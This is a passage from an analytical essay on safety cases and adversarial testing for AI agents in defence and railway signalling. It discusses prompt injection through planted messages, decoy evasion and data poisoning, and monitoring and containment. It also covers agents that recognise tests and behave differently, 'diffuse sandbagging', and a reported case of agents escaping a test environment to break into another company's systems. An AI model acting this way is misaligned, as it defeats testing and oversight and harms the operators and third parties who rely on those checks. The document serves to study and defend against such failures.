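A minor change to the repair agent's model could alter which planted instructions it follows, so repeating old attacks would not be enough. A sensible rule would require a new search for weaknesses whenever the model, its instructions, its tools or its sources of text change. If the agent is later allowed to cancel repairs as well as postpone them, the old argument no longer covers everything it can do, and the team should write a new one.

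Both documents are weaker on cases where the attacker changes but the system doesn't. The swarm tests on Gemini 3.7 Flash showed that a stronger attacking model can make an unchanged agent much less safe. Under the standard, contractors should plan for new technologies and treat a changed operating environment as a possible source of counter-evidence. An accountable person could use either point to demand another test. But no rule lists the release of a stronger attacking model as a reason to retest, and a busy project team could easily miss it.

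Changes by the model's supplier may also fall outside the rules. The contractor has to manage changes "under their control" and monitor those "visible to them", but a company that rents a model may not control the supplier's changes or be told about them. *AI in defence*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, uses a fictional case to show how suppliers' limits on their models can conflict with operational needs. The contract should fix the version of the model and require notice before any change.

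Even that may not be enough in an emergency. The standard requires plans that let the operator return to the previous version where reasonably practicable. An Army depot can keep an old copy of its own software, but it can't go back to a rented model that the supplier has switched off.

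## Testing autonomous weapons in the United States

British defence contractors have to argue in a single document that a system is safe. The Pentagon relies more on testing each weapon and having senior officials review the results. Its main policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. (The Trump administration calls the department the Department of War.)

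Under the directive, an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, although its software may find, track and rank them first. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that American policy prohibits neither kind.

### Two reviews by senior officials

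If the Army wants a drone that searches an area for missile launchers and attacks any it finds without human approval, three officials must approve the drone before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Army needs a second approval before it can use the drone, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research and engineering.

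The first review covers the design and the plans. Officials check that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that the drone will stay within the time and area its commander intends. If it can't, it must break off the attack or ask an operator. There must also be plans to test the drone under realistic conditions, including enemy action.

In the second review, the officials check that the tests assessed how the drone performs under those conditions. They also check that operators have suitable training, that someone will monitor the drone in service, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Lawyers review the weapon at both stages.

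The officials work through a list of conditions, and the directive does not require anyone to explain why those conditions together make the drone safe enough. This avoids the kind of reassuring document that BAE Systems wrote for the Nimrod, but a gap in the evidence can also go unnoticed. For example, the drone might pass every test in open desert and then operate near a town where some buses look like launchers. The author of a safety case would have to claim that the desert results also apply near the town, and a reviewer could challenge that claim.

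Some weapons do not need the senior reviews, including semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles by shooting down incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews for other weapons if there is an urgent military need. Those weapons must still meet the directive's separate testing requirements, but senior officials no longer have to check that the tests took place.

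Outsiders cannot tell how demanding the reviews are. Officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had been reviewed, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The department was still sharing little information in June 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

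The directive also excludes most AI agents that an army might use, because it does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles or systems that are not weapons. For example, it does not cover an agent that breaks into enemy networks or one that schedules repairs.

### What the directive says about adaptive adversaries

Testing must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". This requirement is more direct than anything in the British rules, and it applies however the military buys the weapon.

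The directive does not define "adaptive". One test team might try five decoys chosen in advance. Another might give skilled attackers a copy of the drone's software and three months to find a decoy that fools it. Both could say they had tested the drone against an adversary's countermeasures, but only the second team would have tested it against someone who learns. "Realistic and practicable" is a reasonable limit, since no enemy will build a decoy that costs more than the launcher it protects. But someone has to judge what is practicable, and an enemy with better AI tools needs far fewer resources to practise fooling the drone.

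The directive is clearer about whether an attack counts as a safety problem. Its definition of "failure" includes jamming, decoys, false signals and enemy cyberattacks alongside coding errors and human mistakes. If the enemy tricks the drone into attacking a bus, that is a failure, just as it would be if a bug had caused the attack. A contractor can't leave out enemy interference as sabotage, as a strict reader of the British standard might, and the safety and security teams can't each assume that the other is responsible for it.

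The directive requires the military to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and specifies that this does not mean minimizing risk by never attacking. It gives no figure for an acceptable level, but makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

### How testers examine the AI

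The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) explains how to test AI systems under realistic conditions. Much of it concerns data. Developers use one set of examples to train a model, another to adjust it and a third to evaluate it. Testers keep a fourth set that developers never see and that shares no examples with the other three. This set has to resemble real operations and include situations unlike those in the training data. For example, if developers trained a drone on launchers in the desert, testers might add launchers in snow.

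Keeping this set secret stops developers from adjusting the model to suit the test. According to the manual, the set should also grow over time. But the set is still a fixed list of images, and an enemy can design a decoy that isn't on it. Most of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also done well on fixed lists.

The manual's instructions about deliberate attack vary in strength:

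- Tests of the AI model on its own "may" cover its performance under adversarial attack.
- Test plans must account for conditions that could push the system outside its expected limits, such as malicious data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data used to train or test a model.
- Live-fire testing, which examines how well a system survives and how much damage it does in combat, must include "counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and extraction".

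Evasion means deceiving the system into a wrong result, for example with a pattern painted on a bus. Interrogation means questioning the system to learn about it. Extraction usually means copying a model or recovering its training data, though the manual defines it more vaguely.

The live-fire requirement is strong because it is compulsory and names particular kinds of attack. But it does not specify an attack budget, so a test team could try one painted pattern, record that the drone ignored it and report that it had tested evasion.

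Under the manual, test organisations should help shape contracts to get access to the developer's training data, methods and trained models. With that access, they could use the model's internal calculations to search for decoys that fool it, as Nasr and colleagues did in one version of their attack. An enemy would usually know less about the model, so a drone that withstood such a search would have passed a harder test than most it will face in service.

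The manual's one large gap is that it does not apply to generative AI, which includes language models, or to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. It concentrates on supervised learning, where developers train a model on labelled examples, because test methods for it are the most mature. The Department of Defense promises to extend the manual when test methods for the other kinds mature.

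So the manual covers the drone's image recognition, but not a language model that plans its route or decides which launcher to attack first. Directive 3000.09 would still require realistic testing of that drone against adaptive adversaries, but the testers would have no equivalent instructions for the language model, which an enemy could attack with a planted sentence.

The manual also requires something close to a safety argument. Testers have to define the full range of conditions in which a system will operate, collect evidence and "develop the rationale" for its performance across that range. If they wrote out the evidence and rationale as claims that a critic could challenge, the result would serve much of the purpose of a British safety case.

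### When a weapon needs new tests

The two documents list several changes that can lead to new tests or a new review.

| What changes | Directive 3000.09 | Manual 5000.101 |
|---|---|---|
| The software | Test that critical safety features still work; hold a new senior review if the modified weapon falls outside its earlier approval | State in the test plan what testing must follow when developers retrain a model |
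| The mission, targets or surroundings | Hold a new senior review if they differ substantially for a modified weapon; monitor for changes that require more testing | Monitor for changes that may require more testing |
| The enemy's expected countermeasures | Hold a new senior review if they differ substantially for a modified weapon | Re-evaluate the measures of performance that a changing threat could affect |
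| The data the system receives | Monitor for changes that could cause failures | Detect drift promptly; re-evaluate performance after adding sensors or data feeds |

The row on countermeasures matters most for adversarial testing, because the British rules have no trigger that clearly covers attackers who improve while the system stays the same. The American documents mention changes in the enemy's methods, although the directive's wording is awkward. If the enemy started painting buses to look like launchers and the Army had not modified the drone, a strict reader could say that no new senior review is due, because the rule requiring one refers to modified versions of a weapon. The duty to monitor the "operational environment" would probably still lead to more tests.

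Under the manual, each programme writes its own criteria for retesting after the weapon enters service. Naming specific events would be better than using a vague criterion such as "a significant change in the threat", which would be easy to ignore. One such event is the capture of a drone, because the enemy can then test decoys on it for as long as it likes and use only the ones that work.

### The Pentagon's case for speed

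The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 79 major American weapon programmes and found that the expected time to deliver a first usable version averaged about 12 years, up from 10 in 2019. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) adds that programmes often attribute their delays to problems discovered in testing.

In a July 2025 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that American units lack the small, lethal drones that a modern battlefield requires, and that "lethality will not be hindered by self-imposed restrictions" (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2025). A spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said the task force "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast ..." (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*).

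The department is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together its scattered drone programmes. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is due to start operating by 1 October 2027. Its mission includes building cheap unmanned systems quickly and "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than the United States does.

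Some of this can be justified on safety grounds. A weapon that spends 12 years in development will face an enemy very different from the one its designers had in mind, and much of the evidence about its resistance to attack will be out of date. A military that can correct a drone's software in a week gives the enemy less time to exploit a weakness. For much the same reason, Directive 3000.09 requires testers to confirm that engineers can reprogram AI weapons rapidly.

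But a quick correction is also an untested change. If the engineers need a week to stop the drone from attacking painted buses and the testers need two months to look for new weaknesses, the commander has to choose between a drone with a known fault and an updated one that may have unknown faults. Faster updates are safer only if testing speeds up too, which takes people and equipment.

### A smaller test office

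In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office to drop work that was redundant or not required by law, and to cut its civilian staff. The reorganisation roughly halved the office. In a second memo in November, he called for modern test facilities but also for less oversight of testing and simpler requirements.

The Army, Navy and Air Force have their own test organisations, which do most of the testing, so the cuts did not halve the amount of testing. The central office sets policy, approves the test plans of major programmes and judges, independently of those programmes, whether the tests were good enough. It also issued Manual 5000.101, so the cuts may delay the manual's promised extension to generative AI.

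Small autonomous weapons could lose the most oversight. The law requires the office to approve operational test plans for major programmes, which are the most expensive ones. Cheap drones will often not qualify as major programmes, and an office told to concentrate on its legal duties has less time for them.

The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* puts most of the Pentagon's drones under one manager, who directs their development, purchase and use and reports to the deputy secretary. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior reviews under Directive 3000.09. An independent test office is therefore more important, because the same official supervises the effort to field drones quickly and decides when they may skip those reviews.

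In December 2025, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) published findings on weapons testing in general, rather than AI. It criticised testing for coming too late to help, but did not blame the testers for the delays. It called testing a "canary in the coal mine" that often reveals that a programme was unrealistic from the start. GAO compared the Pentagon's policies with the practices of leading companies, which involve testers early, test in repeated short cycles, use detailed computer models of the product and keep asking users for feedback. Policies for the two acquisition routes that account for most weapons spending largely lacked these practices. GAO examined documents from eight programmes and found no evidence that any of them followed the practices.

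GAO made 13 recommendations for bringing these practices into policy. The department agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one, and GAO stands by all of them. GAO did not assess the November memo, which came out months after GAO sent the department its draft.

Repeated testing in short cycles would suit AI weapons well, since both the software and enemy tactics keep changing, but it would demand more of testers. Officials at several military services told GAO that they struggle to compete with private companies for people with digital skills. Some testers also rely on the programmes they test to fund new tools.

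### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it annually after that. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy that hampered the pace of AI adoption", and tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. It also calls for rigorous testing. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI, and these methods could eventually fill the gap that Manual 5000.101 leaves for language models.

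The new directive was due by 3 September. There was no clear public sign of a revised version by early December, so it is uncertain whether the requirement to test against adaptive adversaries will survive.

One part of the memorandum would help with a problem British contractors face, which is that a supplier can change a rented model without telling anyone. It requires American agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. Companies must not be able to disable such a system either. Testers would then know that the model in service is the one they tested. But a supplier that discovered a dangerous weakness could not switch the model off, and would have to persuade the government to act.

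Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth to ask how the new version would prevent mistaken attacks on American troops. Gallego (2026) also described how an enemy could gain a lot by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon into causing a serious accident. Other countries let American forces use their bases and airspace, and they might withdraw permission after such an accident. The enemy would need only one success at the right moment and wouldn't have to defeat the weapon or make it unreliable, so an average failure rate over many tests would be a poor measure of the risk.

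Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the directive's 2023 version, is not very worried about the rewrite because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. His view is reasonable for faults that make a weapon miss, which soldiers have every reason to report, but weaker for faults that appear only when an enemy looks for them, because soldiers may see nothing wrong until then. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the directive's definitions because people cannot agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

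Congress may put some of the directive into law. The Senate's defence bill for 2027 would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and to share details of its AI safety testing with Congress, NOTUS reports. Incident reports would be especially useful because they would show whether the reviews had missed anything. The bill would also forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it does not define those levels. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep humans in charge of lethal force. The bill had not reached the Senate floor as of June.

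### Human review as an untested safeguard

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 allows weapons that choose their own targets if they pass senior reviews or qualify for an exemption. It does not require a person in the loop for every target. The Pentagon usually answers worries about AI by saying that people make the important decisions, and a defence official told NOTUS that under the department's policies a person is "always in the loop" when the military makes critical decisions.

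Early in the war with Iran, which began in February 2026, an American strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. The military had reportedly labelled the school a military site because of outdated data. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) describes press reports in which American officials blamed old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The military was using Maven, an AI targeting system made by Palantir. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

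Without those findings, nobody outside the military can say whether the software, the data or the people failed. If the press account is right, a person could have stopped the strike but did not. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics at a September hearing in Washington warned that AI may now propose targets faster than people can check them.

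The military reportedly carried out 1,000 attacks with AI's help in the first 24 hours of the war, or one every 86 seconds. Ten people dividing the targets among themselves and working without a break would have had about 14 minutes for each. That may be far too little time unless planners had checked most of the targets months earlier.

A safety case that relies on a person checking every target needs separate evidence that the person will notice when a target is wrong. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 targets listed by software are wrong. Reviewers who catch 90% of these mistakes will let two through, while reviewers who catch half will let ten through. The Pentagon has stated that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command, but assigning responsibility does not show how many mistakes reviewers will miss.

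Testers could measure how well reviewers catch wrong targets by adding some to the list in an exercise and counting how many the reviewers catch at wartime speed. If reviewers caught all 29 of 29 planted mistakes, the zero-failure bound would support the claim that they overlook at most 10%, as long as the mistakes were independent and typical of real ones. Manual 5000.101 already directs testers to examine whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. Directive 3000.09 is weaker here because it only requires the senior officials to verify that a weapon allows people to exercise judgement, not that their judgement catches errors.

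It is also unclear whether the directive covers software such as Maven. It applies to weapons that suggest targets to an operator but excludes systems that are not weapons, and a program that only produces a list of targets might not count as a weapon.

An exercise would have to include mistakes caused by bad data as well as by the software. If the reviewer and the software rely on the same outdated record, the reviewer will probably approve the mistake, however much time they have. An enemy could exploit this by planting false information in a source that both the reviewer and the software use. The reviewer provides a second check only if they also have another source, such as a recent photograph, and time to look at it.

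## Safety arguments from the companies that supply the models

American weapon testers can try to get a developer's training data and models through the contract. A railway or defence contractor that builds an agent on a model rented from a supplier often has less leverage. Its safety case still has to cover the model, so the contractor will look for a safety argument the supplier has already made.

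Most of what suppliers publish is about dangers other than the failures of agents in regulated industries. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026) covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. A model that misroutes a train because someone planted an instruction in the text it reads does not fit easily into any of these categories. Buhl and colleagues wrote their proposals for companies that develop the most advanced models, and excluded businesses that build products on them.

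### OpenAI's guidelines for training

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines for the training stage. OpenAI wants structured safety documents before it continues any of its most advanced reinforcement learning runs. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that goal an "aspirational north star". It doubts that a safety case for an AI model can yet be as rigorous as one for an aircraft or a reactor, because unexpected complexity emerges at each new level of capability.

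Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a news report on the guidelines, describes what the documents should cover:

- In training, developers look for flawed exercises in which a model could score well by cheating. They also track whether the model notices that it is being tested and changes its behaviour.
- To contain the model, they isolate it from other systems, have red teams attack the isolation continuously, and keep tamper-proof records of what agents do.
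- Monitoring has to catch a high share of the known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the training run pauses automatically.

Someone then writes a dissent report on any flaws in the safety case, with a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to reply. The report is similar to the countercase that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. Senior leaders review the result, and any one of them can veto the run. OpenAI has to start a plan for pausing every affected run if staff discover a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, which is a more definite trigger than British defence contractors have.

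But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, whereas a railway uses an independent assessor. OpenAI was also still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

In November OpenAI described the later stages in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company reviews a model before staff may use it and again before release. Its most advanced training runs have no live internet access, and a central system can stop a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so. This gives a buyer some assurance, but the system stops OpenAI's training jobs, not the buyer's agent. A train at 120 km/h covers more than a kilometre in 35 seconds, so a railway would need its own, faster way to stop an agent.

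### Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is closer to a written safety case. One long section concerns misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The argument has eight numbered claims, including these:

- The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing.
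- The misalignment that Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do much harm.
- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely.
- If a model does misbehave, Anthropic's safeguards will probably prevent a catastrophe.

Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment "low" in its 186-page August 2026 risk report, up from "very low" in the previous one, according to a security blogger's reading of it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

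METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reviewed this section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because they thought the models were not capable enough to cause one. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected the risk if it had been higher.

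That last doubt is the most serious for anyone who wants to reuse the argument. If the methods would have produced a reassuring result whether or not the model was safe, the result has almost no weight as evidence by I. J. Good's measure.

Anthropic never claimed to have ruled out misalignment, and it lists four limitations in its argument, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. It also had the right to veto or redact METR's review, and removed nothing. An assessor still has to judge whether the argument supports the conclusion, because a poor argument can reach a correct conclusion. METR had made a similar complaint about a different section of Anthropic's February report, on AI that automates research. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

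METR accepted one part of the argument, that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe. This is an inability argument, like the one in the cyber template, and it weakens with each more capable model. It also covers only catastrophes, so a contractor can't use it to rule out smaller failures, such as a model postponing a brake repair.

Anthropic's argument also focuses on how its own staff use the models. It covers outside customers mainly in one sub-claim, that catastrophic harm from their use is unlikely compared with harm from internal use. The detailed appendix on monitoring describes Anthropic's internal monitoring, which a railway using the models would not have.

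### The agent as a possible adversary

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems, which nobody had told them to target. A safety argument may therefore have to treat the agent itself as a possible adversary, even when no outsider has interfered with it.

Such an agent would have advantages over an outsider. It would work with the operator's tools every day and see how staff respond to its mistakes. It might also be able to tell a test from real work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites earlier work with OpenAI showing that models behave differently when they are aware of evaluation and oversight.

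A clean test record can be almost worthless as evidence of safety if the agent can tell when it is being tested. Suppose a badly misaligned agent would take a forbidden action in 10% of the situations that allowed it. If it never recognised a test, it would have only about one chance in 38,000 of passing 100 tests. If it recognised 98% of the tests and behaved well in those, it would pass all 100 about 82% of the time. A perfectly safe agent would pass every time, so the clean record would be only 1.2 times as likely with a safe agent as with the dangerous one. Running more of the same tests would strengthen the evidence slowly, and using tests that the agent cannot tell from real work would strengthen it much more.

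An operator can make a stronger safety case by limiting what the agent can do. A reference monitor that blocks forbidden actions when an attacker controls the agent will also block them when the agent misbehaves on its own, so evidence that the monitor works against an attacker covers both threats. The red team testing the monitor should have everything the agent has, including its knowledge of the operator's procedures.

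Harm through permitted actions is harder to prevent. Anthropic's report has a separate sub-claim for "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does slightly worse work across many tasks. A maintenance agent could do this by choosing schedules that are each defensible but together wear out the equipment. A monitor that checks each action separately would not catch this. An operator could compare the agent's schedules over several months with schedules from an engineer or from another supplier's model.

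Contractors can list severe hidden misalignment as a defeater and record who accepted the remaining doubt, even if they find it far-fetched for a scheduling program. Anthropic also considers it very unlikely. These steps take little effort, and the monitor is worth having anyway.

### The objection from York

Safety researchers at the University of York doubt that AI companies are writing safety cases in the usual sense. Their paper *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) examines "alignment safety cases", the approach that researchers such as Clymer and Buhl developed for the most advanced models.

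Critics mainly object that these arguments come too late. An AI developer trains a model, tests it, finds no unacceptable behaviour and concludes that it is safe to release. Aircraft engine makers also run tests, such as firing birds into an engine, but passing them is not enough to show that the engine is safe. The maker can also point to design decisions that reduced the chance of failure from the beginning. In industries such as aviation, a safety case starts with development and continues until the system is retired, and a list of hazards guides the work throughout.

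Feakins and colleagues see other signs that the AI researchers adopted the term "safety case" without the method behind it. One published template puts evidence directly under the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, with no argument to connect them. Some researchers suggest separate safety cases for separate stages of training, although decisions at one stage affect the others. One paper implies that arguments about a company's culture matter only for weak models, but Feakins and colleagues think a powerful model needs a well-run company even more. They warn that the result could be "paper safety", in which a safety case merely confirms what its authors already believed, as the Nimrod's did.

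The best reply to this criticism is that much of the evidence has to come from testing, because nobody designs a large model the way engineers design an engine. Design evidence for these models may not exist yet. OpenAI's guidelines, published two months after the York paper, also address part of the criticism, because they require an argument before a training run continues and evidence about how the developer trained the model.

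I would be wrong to treat that reply as complete, however.

The guidelines deal with the supplier's training runs, while the York researchers want one argument that covers a system's whole life. For a railway's agent, that includes years of service under a contractor the supplier may never meet. Only the contractor can write that argument, and it can start on the first day of its project even if the supplier's evidence arrives late.

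The York researchers' preference for established practice is less convincing when they say that safety engineers would be surprised by the idea of a "national security safety case". Safety and security have historically been separate fields, as they point out, but that separation can also mean that neither the safety team nor the security team takes responsibility for adversarial tests of a train's obstacle detector.

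### Where the system ends

A contractor's safety case has to cover the agent's use and environment, but the supplier of a general-purpose model knows neither. If the agent is capable, even the contractor will find them hard to define.

The first question is where to draw the boundary of the system. It could enclose the model alone, or also the supplier's filters, the contractor's instructions, the tools and the databases behind them. An agent that can write and run programs may add parts that were not in the original design, and one that can send messages may pass work to another company's agent. A list of components could therefore become incomplete within days, even if no engineer has changed anything.

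Intended use is just as hard to define. An agent told to "schedule the maintenance" might e-mail a supplier, correct a database or write a script to speed up the job. Customers buy capable agents largely because they can find ways to reach a goal that their designers didn't build in, which less capable programs can't do.

A contractor can define the system boundary by the agent's permissions instead of its components. It decides which computers the agent can reach, which actions it can take there and how long its access lasts, then enforces those limits outside the model. A red team can then try to refute the claim that the agent stays within these limits. The contractor defines intended use as a list of permitted actions, and anything else requires a new approval.

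Limiting an agent's permissions works well for narrow jobs, but it makes the agent less useful, and the contractor will feel pressure to add permissions one at a time. Each addition may look harmless even when the combination is dangerous. For example, permission to read contractors' e-mails and permission to cancel repairs are much more dangerous together than separately. The safety case should therefore cover the whole set of permissions again whenever one changes.

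### Letting outsiders check

Contractors can rarely inspect a supplier's evidence, so they depend on outside assessors who can. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that staff from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. The table compares the terms of two of these assessments with METR's work on Anthropic.

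| Assessment | What the assessors can see | Limits on what they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic's misalignment argument | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, and did neither |
| METR on how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Extensive non-public data | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI (six people, four months) | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | OpenAI may request redaction of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
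| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks) | A handful of models, selected tests and safety case documents | OpenAI may request redactions; no results on models that only its staff use |

A reviewer can get more access without the public learning more. METR saw far more for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) than for the misalignment review, but readers have to take much of it on trust. METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they affected its findings. Redactions can also mislead readers in the supplier's favour. Anthropic's internal risk report included examples, withheld from the public version, that led Jurkovic and colleagues to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a contractor with only the public version would have been too optimistic about it.

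OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged employee-level access in September, but Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Safety researchers told NPR that OpenAI's programme falls far short of the promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees but welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it and the assessors are credible. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and expects a broader assessment in early 2027.

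Access is of limited use without a definite claim to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing is premature because companies do not make structured claims about risk that anyone could clearly verify or refute. Apollo Research's assignment is an improvement because OpenAI has asked it to assess four claims. One is that models have not attempted to subvert controls during internal use, which a single attempt would refute. Another is that strong tests and red teaming do not provoke subversion. The evidence for that claim depends on how good the tests and red teaming were.

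Governments are also asking how to verify what the companies say, although these efforts do not check a particular railway's agent. The House of Commons business committee took up the question in *Guardrails for growth* in November 2026, and California already has a law on it, SB 53. Under that law, companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and public bodies can check their claims. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) calls the law a critical first step, but concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

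### What a buyer can reuse

A contractor can reuse evidence about matters the supplier controls, such as which version of the model it provides, how it protects that version from tampering and how it decided to release it. In British defence, this evidence could help meet JSP 936's requirement for "compelling arguments" about other companies' software. Evidence about the model's behaviour is harder to reuse, because the supplier tested the model without the contractor's tools, documents and rules.

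| Supplier's evidence | What the contractor can use it for | What the contractor still has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Records of training, security and release reviews | Arguing that the supplier is competent and can identify each version | That the version in service is the one the records describe |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour | Choosing between models | That harm stays limited if the tests missed something |
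| Prompt injection tests on the model | Choosing a model, and planning its own tests | How often attacks succeed against the finished agent |
| Tests of safeguards against misuse | Very little, unless its own staff might misuse the agent | That the safeguards do not block legitimate work |

Supplier evidence is most useful for choosing a model. If one model resists planted instructions in 87% of scenarios and another in 5%, under the same attack budget, the contractor has a good reason to prefer the first. But the contractor cannot use the 87% figure in its own safety case, because its agent may read documents that are easier to attack, or have a monitor that makes most successful attacks harmless.

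The contractor therefore has to run its own adversarial search on the complete agent, test the monitor and measure how well staff catch the agent's mistakes. Its safety argument should also show that the most serious harms stay under control even if the supplier's claims are wrong. A misleading risk report would then cause financial loss or inconvenience, but would not remove the only protection against a crash.

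### What a model update invalidates

A new version of the model invalidates the contractor's evidence about the model's behavior, including the adversarial search and any measurement of ordinary performance. The supplier's assurance that the new version is better does not replace that evidence, just as it would not for a self-driving car.

Evidence about the monitor still applies to a new model if the agent's tools, permissions and connections stay the same. So do tests of backup equipment that works without the model. Tests of human reviewers apply only in part, because the new model may make mistakes that are harder to spot.

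Suppliers can also alter an agent's behaviour without changing the model, by adjusting the filters around it or adding instructions to each request. The contract should require notice of these changes too, because a contractor told only about new model versions will miss them.

A supplier's evidence can turn out to be wrong even when nothing has changed. Anthropic disclosed in August that one of its classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests, had a gap that the company did not notice for eleven months. Any safety case that relied on that classifier would have contained a false claim throughout that time. In its guidelines, OpenAI promises early notice to third parties affected by serious misalignment incidents. A contractor needs the same promise for any discovery that undermines evidence it has used.

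Even a careful contractor may have little time to use a model version before the supplier withdraws it. If testing and independent assessment take three months, and the supplier withdraws each version six months after releasing it, the approved agent can run for at most three months before the contractor needs approval for its successor. A longer guaranteed life for each version would help, but a supplier may still have to withdraw a model at once, as Anthropic did in June 2026. The safety case for a railway or an army depot therefore has to show that work can continue safely as soon as the model becomes unavailable.

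## A worked safety case for a train-dispatching agent

Suppliers' evidence covers only the model, so a railway that rents one has to write most of the safety case itself. In the example below, the agent, control area and test results are fictional and the numbers are illustrative, but the signalling rules and accidents are real.

After a breakdown or a fallen tree, dispatchers decide which trains to hold, divert or cancel. *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations* (2026), which tests automated rescheduling in a simulator, reports that some networks carry more than 10,000 journeys a day and that their dispatchers have little time to react. In Britain, Network Rail's *Railway sets course for AI on journey to Great British Railways* (2026) describes a "train service recovery" project that uses AI to predict knock-on delays and plan the response.

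The fictional agent is a language model that reads the timetable, train positions and messages from contractors, such as "the crane is late and we need the siding until four". It re-plans the service and sends route requests, without human approval, to the interlocking, the signalling logic that refuses conflicting routes. Many signalling centres already have software that sets routes from the timetable (Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, *Class investigation into factors affecting safety-critical human performance in signalling operations*, 2020). The new risk comes from the messages, because an attacker can plant instructions in them.

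Few railways could offer a precedent for a train-dispatching agent. Companies typically use language models in their business networks, not in the layers that control equipment, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the American cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies. The guidance warns that attackers can manipulate AI to bypass safety measures, and lists prompt injection among the risks.

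### The top claim and the attacker

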